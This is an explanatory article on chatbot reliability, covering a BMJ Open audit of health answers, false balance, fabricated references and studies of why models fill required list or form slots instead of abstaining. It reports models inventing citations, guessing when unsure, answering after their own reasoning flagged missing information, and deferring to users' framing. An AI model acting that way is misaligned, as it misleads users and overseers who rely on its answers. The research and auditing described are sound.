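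Half the questions were closed and usually had one correct answer. The rest were open and typically called for a list. Business Day's *Medical journal sounds warning about reliability of health information from AI chatbots* (2026) gives "Does red meat cause cancer?" as an example of a closed question and "What are the risks of vaccinating my children?" as an example of an open one. The researchers worded the questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation, which is a common way to stress-test them.

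Two experts in each subject rated the answers. They called an answer problematic if it could plausibly lead a layperson without professional guidance to ineffective treatment or harm. They scored accuracy and completeness, with particular attention to false balance between scientific and unscientific claims. Of the 250 answers, 49.6% were problematic, including 19.6% that were highly problematic. *Grok Had Highest Share of ‘Highly Problematic’ Health Answers in BMJ Open* (Ticong, 2026) gives the counts for the two types of question, and the middle row of this table comes from those counts.

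| Rating | Open questions (125 answers) | Closed questions (125 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Not problematic | 51 (41%) | 75 (60%) |
| Somewhat problematic | 34 (27%) | 41 (33%) |
| Highly problematic | 40 (32%) | 9 (7%) |

Open and closed questions differed mainly in how severe the problems were. Somewhat problematic answers were slightly more common on closed questions, but highly problematic answers were more than four times as common on open ones.

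However, the open and closed questions asked about different things, and all five chatbots got the same 25 open questions. If eight of those questions had drawn a highly problematic answer from every chatbot, they would account for all 40 such answers. The audit therefore shows that the chatbots did worse on these open questions than on these closed ones. It can't show how much better they would have done if the researchers had asked the same open questions in a closed form.

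The chatbots did not differ significantly in overall quality, although Grok gave more highly problematic answers than chance would predict. BMJ Group reports that 29 of Grok's 50 answers (58%) were highly problematic, but this appears to be its total for both levels of problematic answers. *Half of AI health answers are wrong even though they sound convincing* (Eickhoff, 2026) gives 58% as the share of Grok's answers with any problem.

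In *Is a chatbot your doctor?* (2026), a Washington Post article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, Tiller said that Grok's answer to a question about COVID-19 vaccines had "elements of false balance". The answer gave the impression of a scientific debate, although the consensus is that the vaccines help protect against severe illness, hospitalization and death.

An answer can create false balance without making a false statement. Here is an invented example: "Many studies have found that the vaccines reduce hospital admissions. Others question whether the benefits outweigh the risks, and the discussion continues." Both sentences are defensible, and a citation could support each. But the words "many" and "others" make a few dissenters seem like a school of thought comparable to the one supported by a large body of trials and patient records.

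The 49.6% includes plain errors and omissions as well as false balance. It probably overstates how often people meet such problems in practice, as Tiller's team acknowledges, because most users don't word their questions to mislead a chatbot. Eickhoff makes the same point but adds that most health questions are not carefully worded either. The tests used the chatbots' free versions from early 2025, and all five companies have since released much stronger models.

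BMJ Group reports that the chatbots gave few caveats, but Ticong reports that 179 of the 250 answers (72%) had a caveat or disclaimer recommending a medical professional. Both can be true if the disclaimers were general, because advice to see a doctor doesn't tell the reader which points in a list have good evidence behind them. The chatbots rarely declined to answer. Meta AI refused twice, once on anabolic steroids and once on alternatives to chemotherapy, and Tiller considered both refusals reasonable.

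### Ten references on request

Tiller's team also asked the chatbots for ten scientific references to support each answer to a closed question. The median completeness score for the references was 40%. According to Eickhoff, no chatbot produced a fully accurate list in 25 attempts, which matches the number of closed questions each one received. The errors included wrong authors, broken links and nonexistent papers.

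A real paper with a missing or incorrect detail loses marks for completeness, so a score of 40% doesn't mean that the chatbots invented 60% of the papers. Requiring a whole list to be accurate is also strict, because even if 90% of references were perfect and errors were independent, only about 35% of ten-item lists would have no mistakes. At that rate, 25 attempts should still have produced eight or nine error-free lists, so errors must have been much more common than one in ten.

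The requests for these lists resemble the reference requests in Niimi's experiment, in which the models also had to supply ten items whether or not they knew ten. Tiller's team notes that the chatbots do not look up current data by default, so many of the references probably came from memory. The researchers requested references only for the closed questions, which the chatbots answered better. It is unknown how the chatbots would have sourced their lists of vaccine risks, which are much closer to a list of cons.

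### Does the answer follow the shape of the request?

Models may match the kind of answer they give to the wording of the question, which could explain the results of both audits. A question that begins with "why" gets reasons in favour of its premise, a question about risks gets a list of risks, and a request for pros and cons gets points on both sides. This is an inference from the results, since neither team set out to test it.

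The two answers about bottled water fit this explanation well. The same tool had arguments for both positions and gave the ones each question asked for. However, the researchers chose that pair as an illustration, so it can't show how often this happens. The gap between open and closed questions in Tiller's audit also fits, because a closed question can be answered with "no", but a list has to contain something.

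Other studies found similar behaviour. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes research in *npj Digital Medicine* in which models initially complied with up to 100% of illogical medical requests. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) reports that chatbots could get the facts right and still lend legitimacy to conspiracy theories, and that their safeguards were vulnerable to gradual or sympathetic questioning. Those audits concern harmful narratives and long conversations, so they are only indirect evidence about a single request for two lists.

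False balance is harder to explain this way. Many of Tiller's questions were leading, like those from ProCon. "How much raw milk should I drink for health benefits?" takes the benefits for granted, so a model that only followed the wording would recommend an amount, giving a one-sided answer in favour of a false claim. A falsely balanced answer also includes the scientific view, which the question didn't ask for.

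A modified explanation may work better, in which the question's wording pulls the answer towards its premise and what the model has learned about the evidence pulls it back. On a ban on bottled water, the evidence doesn't settle the matter, so the answer follows the premise and is one-sided. On vaccines, the scientific view is too prominent in the training text for the model to leave out, so the answer mixes it with the premise. If this is right, false balance should be most common when a leading question conflicts with strong evidence, and less common when the question is neutral.

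The wording of a question influences the answer, but the subject and the product matter too. Every subject in Tiller's audit had the same number of open and closed questions, yet the chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on nutrition, as CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* reports. Eickhoff attributes this to the available research, which is large and well organised for vaccines and cancer but thin on nutrition, where online advice conflicts. Vaccines have some of the clearest evidence, and therefore the most obvious potential for false balance, but they were among the subjects with the fewest problems. On identical questions that did not invite an opposing point, GPT-5's research tool included one in about 45% of its answers and Copilot in about 5%.

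Answer length may also account for part of the gap between open and closed questions. A list of eight supplements has eight chances to include a harmful one, even if each item is as reliable as a yes-or-no answer.

A direct test would hold the subject constant and change only the wording. Researchers could ask about one settled claim and one contested policy in four ways: a leading "why" question, a yes-or-no question, a neutral open question and a request for three pros and three cons. If the mix of points for and against barely changed, the explanation would be wrong. It would also be doubtful if false balance appeared as often in answers to yes-or-no questions as in the lists of pros and cons. Neither audit included a neutral version of its questions, so their results can't rule out these possibilities.

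### What each test rewards

The two audits also use different standards for a good answer. DeepTRACE requires a point on each side and doesn't check whether the answer is right. Tiller's raters compared answers with the scientific consensus, which the team treated as known. The table shows how five invented answers rate under each standard.

| Subject | Answer | One-sided test | Comparison with consensus |
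|---|---|---|---|
| Whether COVID-19 vaccines prevent severe illness | Only the evidence that they do | Fails | Passes |
| The same | Three points on each side, given equal weight | Passes | Fails |
| The same | The evidence that they do, then a common doubt and why the data do not support it | Passes, if the judge counts the doubt as an opposing point | Passes |
| Whether a city should ban bottled water | Only the case for a ban | Fails | No consensus to compare with |
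| The same | The case for and against a ban | Passes | No consensus to compare with |

The test for one-sidedness fails an accurate answer about vaccines and passes a misleading one. DeepTRACE rates a product as "problematic" if 40% or more of its answers to debate questions are one-sided, regardless of subject. This does limited harm with questions from ProCon, because few of them have purely factual answers. The same threshold would push developers towards false balance if it were applied to Tiller's questions.

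DeepTRACE's rule would also penalise abstention. When Meta AI declined to recommend alternatives to chemotherapy, it gave no points for or against them, so the rule would record a one-sided answer. The user study behind DeepTRACE produced 16 recommendations, and balance was only one of them. Another was that a product should give no answer when it can't find the information, but DeepTRACE has no score for this.

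The judge already sorts every statement, so it would be easy to report the proportion on each side as a finer measure of balance. This would distinguish an answer with 19 points for a ban and one against from an answer with ten of each. Boykoff and Boykoff similarly looked at how newspapers divided their coverage of global warming. The proportion is only useful, though, if someone knows what it should be. A panel of specialists could set a reasonable target for the effect of vaccines on hospital admissions, but any target for a ban on bottled water would depend on the politics of whoever set it.

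The same limit applies to symmetry tests, which compare a product's answer arguing for something with its answer arguing against it. Such a test can reveal that a product defends one political position at length and dismisses the other in a paragraph. GPT-5's research tool might do well, since it readily produced arguments both for and against a ban. But a product that made equally good cases for and against vaccination would also get a perfect score, so the score wouldn't show whether either case matched the evidence.

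Comparison with consensus is also limited, because it works only where a consensus exists. Raters can use it for "Is it safe to get stem cell therapy for Parkinson's disease?", one of Tiller's closed questions, but not to decide whether a patient should accept a small risk for a modest benefit. Even in medicine, experts may agree on the size of an effect but disagree about whether it justifies a treatment.

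In *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact tried to assess chatbot answers for both balance and factual accuracy. Its staff asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks and scored the answers by hand. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. One of the five criteria was factuality, which included whether the answer correctly represented the evidence. Another, called civic responsibility, included whether information on democratically important questions was balanced. An answer that gave two sides equal weight when the evidence favoured one could therefore do well on balance but lose marks for factuality.

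Full Fact's results are more reassuring than Tiller's. On several of the more sensitive civic questions, no chatbot repeated the misinformation that Full Fact was testing for. The main weaknesses Full Fact lists are outdated information, missing caveats about differences between the four nations of the UK, uneven attribution to sources and some inconsistent answers; it does not list one-sidedness. The chatbots were newer than Tiller's and the questions were less adversarial, so the comparison can't show how much the products have improved. Full Fact's benchmark also has only 22 questions, only some of them contested, compared with 168 debate questions in DeepTRACE.

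Health researchers have another scale, DISCERN-AI, which has separate items for balance, sources and uncertainty. *Evaluation of the performance of large language models* gave Gemini and Copilot full marks for "balance and impartiality" on questions about multiple sclerosis, and gave ChatGPT and Grok partial marks. Copilot only partly succeeded in indicating uncertainty, whereas ChatGPT and Grok fully succeeded. A product can evidently do better on balance than on honesty about uncertainty, or the reverse, although one verdict per product is thin evidence for a general pattern.

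### When a second side helps and when it misleads

The best argument for two-sided answers concerns choices that depend on what a person values. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, a review of the field, discusses patients who ask chatbots about subjects such as contraception, infertility and abortion. It warns that neutral-sounding language can leave out relevant alternatives or steer a patient towards a value-laden choice, and that an accurate but unbalanced answer can still compromise the patient's autonomy. A patient who reads only about the benefits of one contraceptive may read nothing false and still make a choice she would not have made if she had also read about its drawbacks. Evidence cannot settle how much she should mind a particular side effect, so the chatbot has no good reason to decide for her by leaving it out.

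Two-sided answers also help people who unintentionally ask one-sided questions. Someone who asks why a city should ban bottled water may not realise that they have asked only for arguments in favour. Even one strong opposing point would show them that the ban is debatable.

Presenting a second side on settled factual questions can do harm. A reader who sees three points for vaccination and three against will reasonably assume that specialists are divided. Tiller argues that an authoritative tone adds false credibility, and that the chatbots mostly do not weigh information by the reliability of its source. Asking for three cons makes the false balance worse, because the model has to supply three even when only one is valid.

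Companies that sell a treatment can supply the missing points. Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026) describes a test of six chatbots, including ChatGPT and Claude, with common questions about Alzheimer's disease, autism and cerebral palsy. The chatbots directed users to potentially misleading information from private medical providers. All three conditions are linked to stem cell treatment, one of the subjects on which the chatbots in Tiller's audit did badly. If a user asks for the pros and cons of such a treatment, a clinic that sells it is likely to have a page supporting each pro. The links would work and the pages would support the sentences that cite them, so the answer could score well for citation accuracy.

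Giving only one side is open to two serious objections, even when the evidence is strong. First, someone has to decide which questions are settled, and a company that gets this wrong will suppress a legitimate dispute for millions of users. Second, an answer that leaves out a popular doubt does nothing to address it, so worried parents who have read that a vaccine is dangerous learn little from a reply that ignores the claim. These objections justify mentioning the dissenting view, but not giving it equal weight. An answer can report the doubt, say who holds it and explain why the evidence points the other way, as in the third row of the table above.

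Most requests for pros and cons mix questions of fact with questions of priorities. Whether COVID-19 vaccines reduce severe illness is a factual question with a clear answer, but whether an employer should require them also involves personal freedom and the protection of colleagues. In the bottled-water report, the 8.5% rise in plastic waste can be checked, while the importance of student jobs at the campus shop depends on priorities. A fair list can have equal columns on the policy and still make clear that some points rest on much firmer facts than others.

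The usual request for three pros and three cons may work against that, since it fixes the number of points on each side before anyone has looked at the evidence. Neither audit tested this kind of request.

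## Why the format can win over the facts

When a user asks for three cons and the evidence supports only two, the model usually writes a third. Researchers have proposed several explanations for this, mostly from work on factual questions, mathematics and data entry. Some explain why the model has nothing true to put in a slot in the format, and others explain why it fills the slot anyway. The difference matters in practice because better sources help a model that lacks the facts but do little for one that can already detect that the slot should be empty.

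### Learned patterns

People who write a "Cons" heading on a web page nearly always have cons to list under it, and authors who begin a reference finish it. A writer with two points rarely adds a blank third item. A model that has learned to continue such text will write cons after the heading and something that looks like a reference after a citation marker, whether or not the evidence exists. This explanation is inferred from how people write, and nobody appears to have counted how often training text leaves these places empty.

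A related problem has a mathematical treatment in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) and its successor in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). Three of the four authors did the work at OpenAI. They compare writing a valid statement with the easier task of sorting statements into valid and invalid ones, in a test where half the statements are valid and half are random errors. They prove that:

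Share of generated statements that are errors ≥ 2 × share misclassified in the sorting test − (valid statements ÷ possible errors) − calibration gap

The calibration gap measures how far the model's probabilities differ from those of the training text. It should be small after the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't tell a true birthday from a false one for people whose birthdays it has never seen. Each person has 364 wrong dates, which makes the middle term tiny. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. It should rarely get a country's capital wrong, because the text repeats capitals many times.

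A model can learn the format of a reference from thousands of examples, but it can't work out the volume and page numbers of a little-known paper from them, just as it can't work out one person's birthday from other people's. This fits Naser's finding that models fabricate more when asked for recent references than when asked for seminal ones.

The proof holds even if the training text has no errors and includes plenty of "I don't know" answers. But it covers only the first stage of training, and later stages can teach a model to abstain. Kalai and colleagues also argue that the errors come from fitting a model to language as a whole, not from awkward openings such as "Adam Kalai was born on". By that reasoning, a "Cons" heading exposes a gap in the model's knowledge but doesn't create it, and the model would invent things as often in prose as in a list.

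### Strict training for format, loose training for abstention

Usman proposes a different cause for the invented answers in PhantomFill. Companies advertise 100% adherence to a schema, and software can enforce it, whereas training only teaches models to prefer abstaining. When the two conflict, the model fills in the format unless the developer has trained it for that conflict. If this is right, a model should abstain in prose but invent answers when a field is required, and different training should change the result.

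Usman did not test the training itself. His indirect evidence is that three Claude models handled the same required fields very differently, and the differences did not follow model size.

*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) describes a training experiment that supports half of the explanation. The researchers trained four small open-weight models on competition mathematics and rewarded only correct final answers, so a refusal scored the same as a wrong answer. Every question included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know. After training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 8% of unanswerable word problems, down from 30%.

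The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and rewarded the model for refusing them. The same model refused 85% of the unanswerable word problems. It also refused 99% of unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located, up from 9% after standard training. Its accuracy on answerable school problems fell from 90% to 85%. The smallest model barely changed when 10% of the problems were unanswerable and needed 30%.

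The factual test contained only unanswerable questions, so some of that 99% could come from a model that had become too ready to refuse. Still, the reward clearly changed how often the models abstained. The experiment did not vary how strictly training enforced a format, so it can't show that format training overrides abstention.

In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether models abstain once their reasoning identifies missing information. They used a model judge to read the reasoning each model wrote before its answer. Even after reinforcement training on questions with missing information, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking abstained on only 63.6% of such questions, although its reasoning identified the problem in 77.8%. It gave unsupported answers to the other 36.4%. At least 14.2 percentage points of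 those answers came after its reasoning had identified the problem, and at most 22.2 points came from failing to identify it. Fixing one of these failures may not fix the other.

### Grading that rewards guessing

Training may favour guessing because of how developers score models. Kalai and colleagues compare models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank.

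Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions. Both know the answers to 60 and have a one-in-four chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly. The first model abstains when unsure and scores 60, with no errors. The second guesses and scores 70 on average, with 30 errors. A leaderboard that reports accuracy will rank the second model higher.

A penalty for wrong answers changes the ranking. If a wrong answer costs L points and the model has a probability p of being right, then:

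Expected score from guessing = p − L × (1 − p)

Guessing has a higher expected score than the zero for abstaining only if p, the probability of being right, is greater than L ÷ (1 + L), where L is the penalty for a wrong answer. With no penalty, guessing never has a lower expected score than abstaining. With a penalty of 1, guessing is worthwhile above 50% confidence, with a penalty of 3 above 75%, and with a penalty of 9 above 90%. (The 2025 paper gives a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3, as does the 2026 version.) With a penalty of 3, the guessing model's average score falls from 70 to −20, while the cautious model's stays at 60.

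The same arithmetic applies to a list. If a rater gives a point for each con that passes inspection and nothing for an empty slot, a made-up third con with a 10% chance of passing scores 0.1 points more on average than leaving the slot empty. The chance is much higher if the rater doesn't open the sources.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its scale may still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains hallucinations. One of the nine, IFEval, uses a program to check whether an answer followed instructions such as a required number of bullet points. If a test like that required three cons, an answer with three doubtful cons would pass, while one with only two well-supported cons would fail. This kind of grading may be one reason that training enforces format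 more strictly than abstention.

The *Nature* version includes an experiment on this conflict. Kalai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 answer 4,326 factual questions twice, and counted a model as abstaining if its two answers disagreed. This reduced errors in all four models but also reduced accuracy, so a developer choosing by accuracy alone would reject it. On the same questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini but made far more errors, getting more than three quarters of the questions wrong.

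These results show that accuracy scores favour guessing, but not that the scores made commercial models guess. To make that link, Kalai and colleagues argue that developers optimise for benchmark scores at every stage, from choosing data to choosing which model to release. This is plausible, and Shi and colleagues provide some of the missing evidence. Under their standard reward, which gave nothing for abstaining, refusals fell in all four models. Khan and Bhuyan tested search agents with a similar reward, given only for correct final answers, and found that the agents cited no more faithfully than the model they started from.

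Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* that how often models abstained hardly changed as the stated penalty for a wrong answer rose from 0.1 to 100 points, which suggests that the models don't weigh the odds themselves. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, GPT-5-nano reported an average confidence of 51% but kept answering at penalties of 10 or more, where answering is worthwhile only with at least 91% confidence.

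Wang and colleagues conclude that models have information about their uncertainty but don't act on it, which fits GPT-5-nano better than some of the others. Qwen3-Next-Think reported an average confidence of 94%, and if that estimate had been accurate, answering would often have been the right choice. Across the ten models, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy on this test ranged from 47 to 85 points, so much of the failure to abstain was due to overconfidence. Both overconfidence and failure to act on uncertainty are compatible with the argument of Kalai and colleagues, which concerns the behaviors that training selects and doesn't require a model to calculate anything.

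### Votes for the look of evidence

Developers also train models on people's preferences between answers, so a model could learn to add citations because people like them. The best data on this come from *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a website where users asked two anonymous models with web search a question and voted for the better answer. In seven weeks it collected about 24,000 conversations and 12,000 votes on 13 models.

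The researchers estimated how each feature of an answer related to its chance of winning. A positive coefficient means that answers with more of the feature tended to win.

| Feature of the answer | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Length | 0.334 |
| Number of citations | 0.209 |
| Citations that support their claims | 0.29 |
| Citations irrelevant to their claims | 0.27 |
| Citations that contradict their claims | No significant effect |

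A coefficient of 0.209 is modest, since a one-unit increase on the study's normalised scale would turn an even contest into roughly 55 to 45. More strikingly, irrelevant citations were associated with winning almost as strongly as supporting ones.

The evidence on irrelevant citations covers only some of the votes. Checking sources was expensive, so the researchers did it for only about 800 conversations, using a language model as the judge. The analysis is also correlational. Models that searched more widely cited more sources, and users may have preferred their answers for reasons other than the citations. Users did distinguish between types of source. Answers that cited Wikipedia did slightly worse, perhaps because its articles are broad and often out of date on current events.

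These votes can explain how models behave only if they or similar judgments also shape training. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that such judgments do. Developers commonly train a reward model to predict which answer people will prefer, then train the language model to score well with it. If people favour confident, fluent answers, the reward model learns that preference, and a fabrication can score higher than an admission of ignorance. The same argument should apply to citations, but Miroyan and colleagues did not test this by training a model on their votes.

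This explanation predicts that models will add too many citations, both real and invented. It better explains why a model might cite a page about office lighting for a claim about leg strain than why the model wrote the claim.

### No page that fits the slot

In a product with web search, the model may cite a poor source because the search didn't find a better one. Suppose someone asks for a third con of standing desks, and the search returns pages on ergonomics, office design and back pain, none of which supports a third con. The model writes one anyway and cites the closest page. If this explanation is right, the bad citations should mostly be real sources that fit the claim badly, especially for obscure arguments, and few should be invented.

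Audits showed much the same pattern. Citation precision was low on debate queries, and when Miroyan and colleagues inspected irrelevant citations, they found that models had cited loosely related sources and made up connections between source and claim. But an audit doesn't show whether a suitable page was missing or the model overlooked it. To find out, researchers would have to control which pages the search can return and check whether the citations get worse when they remove the suitable ones.

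Even then, a gap in the search results would explain only the model's choice of source. The model could still leave the slot empty, so one of the other explanations is needed to account for why it doesn't. Kalai and colleagues point out, for example, that right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing after a failed search just as it does when there is no search.

### Deference to the user's framing

A request for three cons assumes that three exist, and a model that has learned to agree with its users may accept that assumption. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), which reviews explanations of hallucination, traces this tendency to training on human feedback, because raters prefer answers that agree with them. If deference is the cause, a model should decline to answer less often when the user is more insistent.

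*Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) found the opposite in two of its four models. When the evidence was neutral and the user insisted on a claim, abstention rose by 41 points in gpt-oss and 21 in Qwen3.5. It barely changed in Gemma, and Nemotron almost never abstained under any condition. But the insistent user also asked the model to confirm the claim, and the study counted "I can't confirm that" as abstaining, so the form of the question may explain part of the increase.

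Abstention fell by 32 points in Gemma and 7 in gpt-oss when the conversation already contained a confident statement by the assistant. This effect may matter more in lists. When a model reaches the last item in a list of three pros and three cons, it has already written five confident points with citations, and admitting that it found no sixth would break the pattern. The study did not test lists, so the comparison is only suggestive.

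PhantomFill is also evidence that deference to the user is not the full explanation. In every format, the question assumed that people had reacted to the post, but GPT-5.5 consistently accepted that assumption only when the fields were required, so something besides the user's framing must have changed its answer.

### Missing facts or compliance?

If a model invents things because it lacks the facts, it should do so in free text as well as in a form. If it does so to comply with the format, it should be honest until the format requires an answer. In PhantomFill, GPT-5.5 fits the compliance explanation, while most of the open-weight models invented reactions regardless of format. Ignorance, or a failure to notice that anything was missing, is enough to explain the behavior of those open-weight models.

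In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, Kim and Jung (2026) tried to rule out ignorance as the cause of a model's wrong answers. They took ten-option multiple-choice mathematics questions and kept those that a model answered correctly in every run. They then deleted the right option and told the model to abstain if none of the rest was valid. Choosing any option would lose the model a point.

GPT-5 still chose a wrong option in 10.2% of these cases, Claude Sonnet 5 in 19.4% and GPT-4.1-nano in 45.5%. Qwen3-8B had the lowest rate, 8.6%, though the researchers could score only about 77% of its responses. Raising the penalty from half a point to two points changed no model's rate by more than 1.5 percentage points. The wording of the instruction mattered more. Gemini 3.0 Flash's error rate fell the most proportionally, from 31.2% when the prompt gave only the scoring rule to 9.1% when it also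 said that there might be no valid option.

A model may pick the right answer from a list by elimination, even if it couldn't have produced that answer unaided. When a model calculates an answer that isn't among the options, it may also be reasonable for it to treat its own arithmetic as the likely error. These possibilities weaken the case that compliance alone explains the errors. But it is hard to attribute all the errors to missing knowledge, because that change in the instruction removed about a third or more of them in each of the six models the researchers tested this way.

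The table sets out what each explanation predicts and how well the evidence supports it.

| Explanation | Main prediction | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Learned patterns | Invention in prose and lists alike, mostly about rarely mentioned facts | Proof for the first stage of training; argument for "Cons" headings |
| Strict format, loose abstention | Honesty until a slot is compulsory | Experiments on format and on rewards for abstaining; argument that format training wins the conflict |
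| Grading that rewards guessing | Filled slots wherever a blank earns nothing | Proof that guessing pays; one training experiment on small models; argument for commercial models |
| Look of evidence | More citations, whether or not they support the claim | Correlation with votes; argument that the votes shape training |
| Retrieval gaps | Real sources that fit badly | Observation of finished answers |
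| Deference to the user | Fewer abstentions under pressure | Experiment with mixed results |

Several of these explanations could apply to the same answer. A model may not know a third con because its training text rarely mentions one, write one anyway because training never rewarded it for leaving a blank, and cite a poor source because the search found nothing better. The explanations are compatible, and no study has measured them together to find how much each contributes.

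### Is this just ordinary hallucination?

A sceptic could accept these results and still argue that the format causes few of the errors. Models also make unsupported claims in prose, but a list separates the claims and attaches a citation to each, which makes the errors easier to find and count. A quota also increases the number of claims, and the extra ones are the model's lowest-confidence claims.

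*Factuality on Demand* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the last point some support. It starts from the premise that a model's knowledge is unevenly reliable, so longer and more detailed answers tend to contain more errors. People usually give the facts they are sure of first and add doubtful details only when asked, but a user who requests three cons is asking for the doubtful details at once.

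*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* also cites a proof by Xu and colleagues (2024) that every language model must hallucinate on some inputs. If some errors are unavoidable, errors in lists may not need a separate explanation.

The main argument against blaming a lack of knowledge is that results can change while the knowledge stays the same. GPT-5.5 gave different answers for the same post when the format changed. Niimi found that reasoning made models more likely to alter a real paper's details to fit the journal-only rule. Gu and colleagues' model answered questions already identified as incomplete in its reasoning.

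Gong and colleagues found that Mistral-7B produced biographies that were at least 90% accurate only 5.5% of the time. Instructing it to include only information it was 90% confident about did not help (3.8%). When the researchers removed the facts the model was least confident about from its answers and trained it on the edited versions, the rate rose to 12.6%. The model's confidence was evidently some guide to which facts were doubtful, but the instruction alone did not make it leave them out.

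The proof by Xu and colleagues doesn't settle the matter either. Kalai and colleagues describe a simple program that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It would have limited use, but it would not hallucinate. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* makes the same point about language models, which can abstain when uncertain even if they can't answer every question.

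The sceptic has a stronger argument about the weaker models in PhantomFill, which also invented reactions in prose. The case for compliance also relies heavily on GPT-5.5, which invented answers mostly in fields with fixed choices, whereas a con in a pros and cons list is free text.

Models can also fill a list without hallucinating. Barali and Paudel's models padded a list with real but irrelevant lines from the document, and the simplest explanation is that the format required another item.

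## What readers check and what reaches print

A reader can often catch a model's bad citation by opening the source, but the available evidence on clicking suggests that people seldom do. Some then copy the references into their own work, and invented references now appear in journals and court filings.

### Watching researchers use cited answers

Venkit, Laban and colleagues (2024), in *Search Engines in an AI Era*, gathered the complaints that later became the basis of the DeepTRACE audit. They watched 21 people who had or were pursuing doctorates, for 90 minutes each by video. Each person used Google and either Perplexity, Bing Copilot or YouChat, which answer with citations. Participants began with technical questions from their own fields, so they could judge the answers. They then gave their views on subjects such as zoos and asked leading questions slanted for or against those views.

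The researchers sorted the complaints into 16 failures, and these are the ones that matter most for cited pros and cons:

| Failure | Participants who raised it (of 21) |
|---|---|
| The cited source does not support the statement | 21 |
| The answer gives only the side that the question implies | 19 |
| The answer takes from a source only the points that suit the question | 19 |
| A claim has no citation | 18 |
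| The answer sounds too confident | 16 |
| Checking the answer takes extra work | 14 |
| Several citations lead to the same content | 12 |

The usual citation scores do not detect selective use of a source. One participant opened a page that discussed both pros and cons and found that the product had taken only the arguments the question called for. Such an answer can have perfect citation precision because every sentence in it can match its source.

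These participants knew their subjects, and the researchers encouraged them to open links. One of them described a different habit: "I'll just see that there is a source. That's it. I don't verify it."

Even under observation, participants opened few sources. They clicked on an average of 3.8 results per question in Google, but only 0.8 to 1.3 sources in the three products. That gap exaggerates the difference in care, because Google offered more links and people had to click on one to get a full answer. The effect of their own opinions is more telling. With the cited-answer products, they clicked on 1.72 sources when the question went against their view and 0.48 when it agreed. (The paper's text swaps two of the averages in this comparison, so these come from its table.)

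Someone reading a list of pros and cons may likewise check the column they dislike and accept the other. A padded or badly sourced item would then be most likely to go unnoticed in the column the reader already favours. The study did not test such lists, and its participants were few and unusually well trained.

### How often people open the links

Larger studies have measured clicks in ordinary searches. *Pew Research Demonstrates Sharp Impact of AI Overviews on Publisher Search Traffic* (Cross-Kovoor, 2025) describes a month of search data from 900 US adults, who were about half as likely to click on a link when Google showed an AI summary. Links inside the summaries drew even fewer clicks, as the headline of Campaign Asia's *1% click-through rate* indicates.

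However, searches with and without a summary differ in other ways, such as length. Google produced summaries for 53% of searches of ten or more words but only 8% of those with one or two. A randomised trial by Saharsh Agarwal and Ananya Sen avoids this problem by using a browser extension to assign 1,000 people at random to Google with or without its AI summaries, according to MediaCat's *Study: Google AI Overviews slash clicks by 40%*. The summaries cut clicks by 40% and did not make users more satisfied.

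The best-known figure for chatbots is weaker evidence. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, reports that only about one in four ChatGPT users say they follow links. The figure comes from a UK survey that Ipsos conducted for the AOP, an association of online publishers, which has an interest in the subject because its members lose traffic to AI products. In the survey, 26% of ChatGPT users said they would click on at least one media link in a response, compared with 34% for Google searches with an AI summary.

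These are statements about what people would do. The 34% is far above the 1% Pew observed for links in the same kind of summary. The two studies covered different countries and counted different things, but a gap that wide suggests people overstate how often they click, so the true rate for ChatGPT may be well below one in four.

A click is also an imperfect measure of checking, because people open links to read more, and many searches, such as one for a shop's opening hours, need no checking. Someone who asks for a source for every pro and con may be more careful than the average searcher, or may only want references to put in a document.

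Readers who don't open the sources can judge an answer only by what they see. Miroyan and colleagues found that people voted for answers with more citations, even irrelevant ones, and the products that Liu and colleagues' raters found most useful tended to have less precise citations. A Press Gazette article on the Ipsos survey adds that people's opinion of a news brand cited in an answer determines whether they trust the answer. Relying on the brand is sensible if the cited article supports the claim, but otherwise the outlet's reputation lends credibility to something it never published. The survey asked about brands and did not test how people react to wrong citations.

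### Two advisers who disagree

Presenting two sides can also help people judge a claim, even when only one side is right. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested this with 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against journal articles. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block viral aerosols less well than surgical masks. The 68 participants, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, said whether each claim was true, received help from an AI and then answered again.

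In the debate version, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite answers over three rounds, citing sources the researchers had supplied. The participant could question either copy. In the comparison version, a single copy argued for one answer, which was right about half the time. Each version had 448 sessions, which lasted about 11 minutes on average.

| Participants and type of help | Correct before (%) | Correct after (%) |
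|---|---|---|
| All, debate | 63.2 | 70.1 |
| All, single adviser | 61.4 | 60.0 |
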